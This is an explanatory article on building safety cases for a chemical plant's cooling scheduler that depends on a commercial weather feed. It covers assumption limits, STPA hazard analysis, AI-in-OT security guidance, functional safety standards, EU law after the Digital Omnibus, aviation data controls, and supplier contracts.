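Even if a plant has input checks, action limits and a fallback, an inspector may still ask how the operator knows they are enough. In hazardous industries, operators usually answer with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) cites an international definition that also requires the argument to state its assumptions. At a plant that buys data, the assumptions need the most attention, because an argument that was sound when engineers signed it can fail a year later if another company changes its software.

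### Turning "good enough" into a limit

An assumption such as "the forecast is good enough" is no use in a safety case, because no observation could prove it wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act in the physical world, recommends recording five things for each condition a system relies on: the assumption, the signal that tests it, the threshold, the response with its deadline, and the person or body with authority to resolve the problem.

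The cooling plant can calculate its threshold from the reserve, which covers a forecast up to 1.33 °C too low. An alarm at that point would come too late, however. If the outdoor temperature rises by 3 °C an hour while the forecast stays flat, the gap grows by 0.5 °C in the ten minutes that a standby chiller needs to start. It can grow by another 0.25 °C between checks five minutes apart. Even with an automatic start, the limit has to be

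1.33 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.58 °C.

A gap of 0.58 °C corresponds to about 87 kW of predicted load. Ordinary errors in that prediction have a standard deviation of 100 kW, as given earlier, so the standby chiller would start on roughly 19% of afternoons with nothing wrong with the feed. If the plant doubled its reserve to 400 kW, the limit would rise to 1.92 °C and ordinary errors would exceed it on about one afternoon in 500. The operator has to choose between frequent extra starts and more running capacity, which was not clear when the assumption was stated vaguely.

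The plant's list of assumptions might then look like this.

| Assumption | Limit | Monitor | Response | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast for the current hour is not much too low | 0.58 °C below the roof thermometer, after allowing for the usual gap | Comparison every five minutes | Start a standby chiller at once | Shift supervisor |
| The forecast is recent | Issued within the last 2 hours 40 minutes | The provider's timestamp | Change to the fallback schedule before the limit passes | Control engineer |
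| The provider has not changed its method | Running sum of daily gaps below 5 | CUSUM, and the provider's notices | Use the fallback from the same day until engineers refit the model | Control engineer |
| The load formula still fits the plant | Average error below 60 kW over a month | Chilled-water meter, on days without a shortage | Refit the model within a month | Process engineer |
| The roof thermometer is accurate | Within 0.2 °C of a reference instrument | Calibration twice a year | Replace it, and run extra capacity until then | Maintenance manager |

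The thermometer needs its own row because other rows depend on it. If the thermometer read 1 °C too low, the forecast could be 1.58 °C too low before the alarm sounded, which is more than the reserve covers. Naming owners also matters because a provider's email about an upgrade may well go to the purchasing department, which has no reason to know that the scheduler depends on the old version.

### How much a good record proves

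Herd and Heinemann describe how to connect such limits to the safety case using safety performance indicators, a term from the UL 4600 standard for autonomous products. Each indicator sets a measurable threshold for one claim in the safety case, and if the measurement crosses that threshold, the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as cooling shortages. Leading indicators, such as the difference between forecast and measured temperatures, can give a warning before harm occurs.

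They also express confidence in a claim as three numbers that add up to 1. After r observations that support the claim and s that contradict it,

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2),

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

Ten good afternoons give a belief of 0.83 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Ninety-eight good afternoons and two bad ones give a belief of 0.96 and an uncertainty of 0.02.

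If the provider then changes its method and the next three afternoons are all bad, belief falls only from 0.96 to 0.93, because the long good record outweighs the new evidence, even though that record was built under the old method. Herd and Heinemann's method therefore moves belief directly to disbelief when violations occur, instead of just adding them to the count. They demonstrated it on a simulated car that detects traffic cones, so its value in a plant is untested. A cruder remedy would be to restart the count after every known change of provider, method or model.

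Most existing monitors are simpler. *CUBICS* (2026), another paper on learned components, points out that they typically report whether the system has broken a limit, but don't estimate how likely it is to fail. Such monitors don't give an operator the failure rate needed to calculate demands on the shutdown system.

### Four ways a chiller command can be unsafe

Limits and monitors protect only against hazards that someone has anticipated. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case covers all the significant ones. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one such search, and it treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than a chain of part failures. It suits the cooling plant because a wrong forecast can cause a shortage there even when every machine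 works.

*RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, lists five steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, map who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, work out how each could arise, and write requirements to prevent them. For the cooling plant, the loss is injury or damage from an overheated reactor, and the hazard is chilled water above 12 °C while the reactors are running. The scheduler sends commands to the chillers' controllers, and operators can override it.

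The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways a command can be unsafe and states that there are no others. The table applies them to the command that runs a chiller.

| Way | Unsafe command | Possible cause in the outside data | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The scheduler doesn't start another chiller when the load is about to exceed running capacity | The temperature feed is frozen at 24 °C on a 30 °C afternoon | Running capacity must cover the load at the roof temperature, plus any rise before another chiller can start |
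| Wrongly given | The scheduler starts every chiller in the same minute | A faulty file forecasts 41 °C | Chillers must start one at a time, with a set interval between them |
| Too late | The scheduler starts a large chiller less than 40 minutes before the load requires it | The provider begins labelling each value with the end of the hour | The start command must go out at least 40 minutes ahead, and staff must check the time labels after every format change |
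| Stopped too soon | The scheduler stops a chiller that the load still requires | The provider forecasts a thunderstorm that never arrives | A chiller must keep running until the roof thermometer confirms the drop |

In the second row, starting every chiller at once could leave the plant with no cooling. A large electric motor can draw several times its normal current while it starts, so if all the motors start together, they could trip the main breaker. At a load of 6,500 kW, the water would then warm from 7 °C to 12 °C in less than three minutes. This might surprise the plant's engineers, since too much cooling looks only wasteful and they start every chiller as a cautious response to many faults. A forecast of 41 °C would also pass a July range check of 5 to 42 °C.

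In the last row, suppose the provider forecasts 22 °C and the temperature stays at 30 °C. Without a minimum capacity, the plant would be 1,000 kW short after using its reserve, and the water would reach 12 °C in about 17 minutes. A restriction on restarting chillers too soon could make this worse.

Analysts can't delete a row from the table of unsafe commands just because the plant has an independent shutdown. Leveson and Thomas treat STPA as a worst-case method, in which safeguards may fail or be insufficient. Analysts also have to describe each unsafe command in terms of the plant's true state, not what the controller believes, because a wrong belief is usually the cause they are looking for.

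The handbook's list of causes closely matches the cooling plant's data problems. A controller can receive wrong information, such as a falsified temperature. It can misinterpret correct information, as the old model does after the provider corrects its 2 °C fault. Information can arrive late or never, which is particularly dangerous if the software assumes a default value. The design may also lack the information, for example because nobody recorded the usual gap between forecast and thermometer.

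A correct command can also lead to the hazard if the equipment doesn't carry it out. For example, the maintenance planner might misread the unit of the predicted load and have technicians take apart a chiller that the scheduler later tries to start. The scheduler should check that cooling output rises after each start command, and start another machine if it doesn't.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) lists dangers and requirements but doesn't estimate how likely the dangers are. A team that doesn't know about the maintenance planner may also leave it out of the analysis.

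### The December 2025 guidance

Security guidance from government agencies includes some of the same requirements. On 3 December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which is voluntary.

CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to ask vendors whether a product can work on site, or without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. Operators also need to ask what the product does while disconnected, because a vendor could answer "yes" for a scheduler that only repeats its last set-points for a day. The cooling plant could find out by disconnecting the service on a mild day, with staff ready to take over.

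The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI service has no lasting access to the plant's network. A server inside the plant opens the connection and sends readings to a buffer network, and the firewall blocks every connection that starts outside. This works well for maintenance prediction, where a person reads the result. A scheduler is harder to separate because a forecast or set-point has to enter the plant's network. The plant could let a server in the buffer network fetch the forecast file, copy out the 24 hourly temperatures and discard everything else. This would stop malicious code hidden in the file, but a wrong temperature would still reach the scheduler.

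The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for doing so. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. Products, however, are becoming more autonomous, as the fully autonomous chiller control at Darmstadt shows. The agencies advise more firmly against letting language models make safety decisions, partly because these models can produce plausible but false answers.

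Operators will have difficulty finding a standard to follow. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office IT and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that industrial sites require.

### Functional safety standards

The basic standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition dates from April 2010, according to IEC. Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Process plants mainly use IEC 61511, which applies the same principles to safety instrumented systems. IEC still lists the 2016 edition of the main part of IEC 61511, with a 2017 amendment, so a new safety case for the cooling plant's reactor shutdown would rely on rules written before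 most of these learned components existed.

The new edition of IEC 61508 will deal with AI mainly by sorting it into classes. Engineers can assess class I software with existing functional safety methods. Class II needs additional methods, which may be enough, and no adequate methods are known for class III. A 2025 draft on the *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* page of BSI, the British standards body, applies the standard to class I, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to IEC, the part on software also adds requirements for regression testing. These tests check that a change has not broken something that used to work, so they are directly relevant to retrained models.

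TS 22440 is the planned successor to the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The 2024 report describes methods but sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The cooling plant is an example of the second case because conventional sensors and logic protect reactors that depend on a learned schedule.

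The first part of TS 22440 will turn this into requirements for use alongside the existing standards, according to the German standards body DIN. BSI says the series will also consider how security threats can affect safety. The third part of the series, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to a listing of the ISO/IEC project. The class II rule in the draft of IEC 61508 therefore relies on an unfinished series.

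IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard analysis but refers them elsewhere for most countermeasures, chiefly to the IEC 62443 series. That series covers network segmentation, security levels and the secure management of components. Certification under it can cover both products and supplier practices, according to the International Society of Automation's *Instituto Costarricense de Electricidad Partners with ISASecure* (2026). A certificate for the scheduler's vendor would be useful evidence of how the vendor protects its updates, but not evidence that the weather company's temperatures are right.

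### European law after the 2026 postponement

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including rules on training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed these requirements. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final text uses fixed dates instead of waiting for the Commission to judge that the supporting rules are ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies that the deadlines could therefore stay the same even if the standards are late again.

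| Type of high-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| Safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components of machinery | Most duties don't apply directly; equivalent rules are to come under the Machinery Regulation |

The AI Act's treatment of machinery is easy to misread. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists machinery among the products with an August 2028 deadline, but the amendment also moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's annex. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the move was meant to spare manufacturers from complying with two regimes at once.

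Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece, argues that the change leaves workers without equivalent protection until the Commission adds AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, which it has until August 2028 to do. The regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, already covers part of this gap. It requires that a connection to a remote device must not lead to a hazardous situation, and that safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning be independently assessed.

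The AI Act's high-risk rules are unlikely to bring the cooling plant's scheduler under either regime. The operator treats it as an efficiency tool, and the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes electricity, gas, heating and water supply but not chemical works. The rules would more likely cover a grid operator's learned protection system.

Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This gives a company a reason not to update an old model, even when its errors are growing. A vendor's remote update could also bring a system under the Act, so the operator needs to know what the update changes.

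### How aviation controls supplied data

Aircraft have depended on outside data for decades, and aviation's rules for that data are much stricter than the guarantees a plant normally gets from a weather provider. The International Civil Aviation Organization classifies aeronautical data as routine, essential or critical, according to how likely corrupted data are to put a flight in severe danger. The position of a runway's threshold, for example, is critical. Each type of data also has a required accuracy and resolution.

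European rules require formal arrangements between the organisations that produce such data and those that publish them, and a record of each value's origin. Companies that prepare navigation databases for aircraft must be certified. Important changes take effect on common dates 28 days apart, and users should receive them at least 28 days in advance. Under a similar rule, the cooling plant's operators would have learned of the 2 °C correction four weeks before it took effect.

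Aviation can't make the same demands of weather forecasts, because nobody can guarantee tomorrow's wind. Airlines allow for that uncertainty by carrying reserve fuel and, where the rules require it, enough fuel to reach another airport. The plant can distinguish between its data sources in the same way. It can insist on a correct figure with a known origin for a chiller's capacity, because someone can measure and confirm it. It can ask a weather company for advance notice and a record of past errors, but it has to cover the remaining error with running capacity.

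### Should outside data ever feed a safety function?

The cooling plant's shutdown uses only its own sensors, and many safety engineers would say that every safety function should. The example supports this view. A safety function at integrity level 2 that acts only occasionally may fail on at most 1 in 100 demands. The ordinary forecast is low enough to use up the reserve on 2.3% of afternoons, which is more than twice that limit even before counting failures of the logic or valves. A provider can also change its method without notice, which invalidates the plant's earlier tests.

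A more serious objection is that the shutdown and the scheduler could fail from the same cause. If both relied on the same forecast, one false number, whether from an error or an attacker, could create the cooling shortage and also keep the shutdown from responding to it. IET recommends a precautionary approach when consequences can be severe and there is uncertainty, which applies to a live feed from a company that the operator can't inspect.

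Outside data can improve safety by warning of dangers that local sensors detect too late. Strong earthquake shaking travels at about 3.5 km a second, so it takes 20 seconds to reach a plant 70 km away. Seismometers near the source can send a warning that arrives well before the shaking, perhaps leaving ten seconds to close a feed valve. A plant that refused all outside data would lose that time. Airliners also warn pilots of high ground by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map compiled by other organisations, and the warning would be far less useful without that map.

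Ownership is also a poor measure of quality. A national weather service may maintain its instruments better than a chemical company maintains the thermometer on its own roof. Engineers already send safety signals over networks they don't trust, using codes and time limits to detect corrupted, repeated, late or missing messages. But these checks, like the signature on a forecast file, can't show that the data was correct when it was sent.

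A one-way rule answers most of the objections. Outside data may trigger the safe action early, but may never delay or block it. If the earthquake warning fails, the local sensors shut the reactors down as they would have without it. The operator should also leave the warning out when calculating how reliable the shutdown is, unless the provider can supply evidence that the warning is reliable.

The rule works only if the action is safe at any time, which is not always true of a shutdown. Stopping a reaction halfway can leave unstable material in the vessel. A false warning sent to every plant in a region could shut down so many at once that the sudden drop in demand disturbed the electricity grid. The decision is easier for the cooling plant, whose shutdown doesn't need a weather forecast because the reactors' own temperature sensors provide more direct information. Verified stored data,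 and warnings of events that no local instrument could detect in time, are much easier to justify in a safety function than a live commercial feed.

### Who answers for a provider's change

If a reactor overheats after the weather provider corrects its forecast, the plant's operator will normally be held responsible first. EU workplace law requires employers to ensure their workers' safety in every aspect related to the work, and buying a service doesn't transfer that duty to the seller. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to agree on roles with AI vendors, equipment suppliers and integrators in advance, so that these are clear after an incident.

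The supplier may share the liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a digital service it built into a product if the product needs that service to perform its functions. If the scheduler's maker includes the weather feed, a worker injured because of a defect in the feed may have a claim against the maker. If the plant buys the forecast separately, the claim is probably weaker, because the directive doesn't treat information by itself as a product. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes, so the operator could not use it to recover the cost of a ruined chiller.

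The operator depends on its contracts for most other matters. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend terms that require vendors to explain their AI features, state where the models are hosted, supply a list of software components, and disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The table adds terms that would matter to the cooling plant.

| Contract term | What the plant gains | What remains uncovered |
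|---|---|---|
| 30 days' notice of changes, with old and new forecasts side by side | Time to measure the difference and refit the model | Changes that the provider regards as too minor to announce |
| 99.9% availability | A refund if the service does worse | The 43 minutes of downtime a month that the term allows |
| Disclosure of known faults | An early warning | Faults that nobody has found |
| Access to the old model version for a year | Time to test the new one, and a way back | An old version that no longer suits the data |
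| Compensation for losses | Money after an accident, often up to a cap | The accident itself |

The availability figure allows a single outage of 43 minutes, which is longer than the 27 minutes the reserve covers on a rapidly warming day. A safety case should therefore cite a contract as evidence that the plant will probably receive notice, and rely on equipment for the cooling.

A small customer may not get these terms, since a weather company with thousands of users has little reason to negotiate with one chemical plant. The operator could buy from a specialist reseller that accepts stricter duties, though this adds another company to the supply chain. A contract also binds only the parties to it. If the provider's forecasts come from a public weather service that upgrades its model, the provider can pass on the notice it receives, but it can't promise that the service will delay the upgrade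 until the plant is ready.
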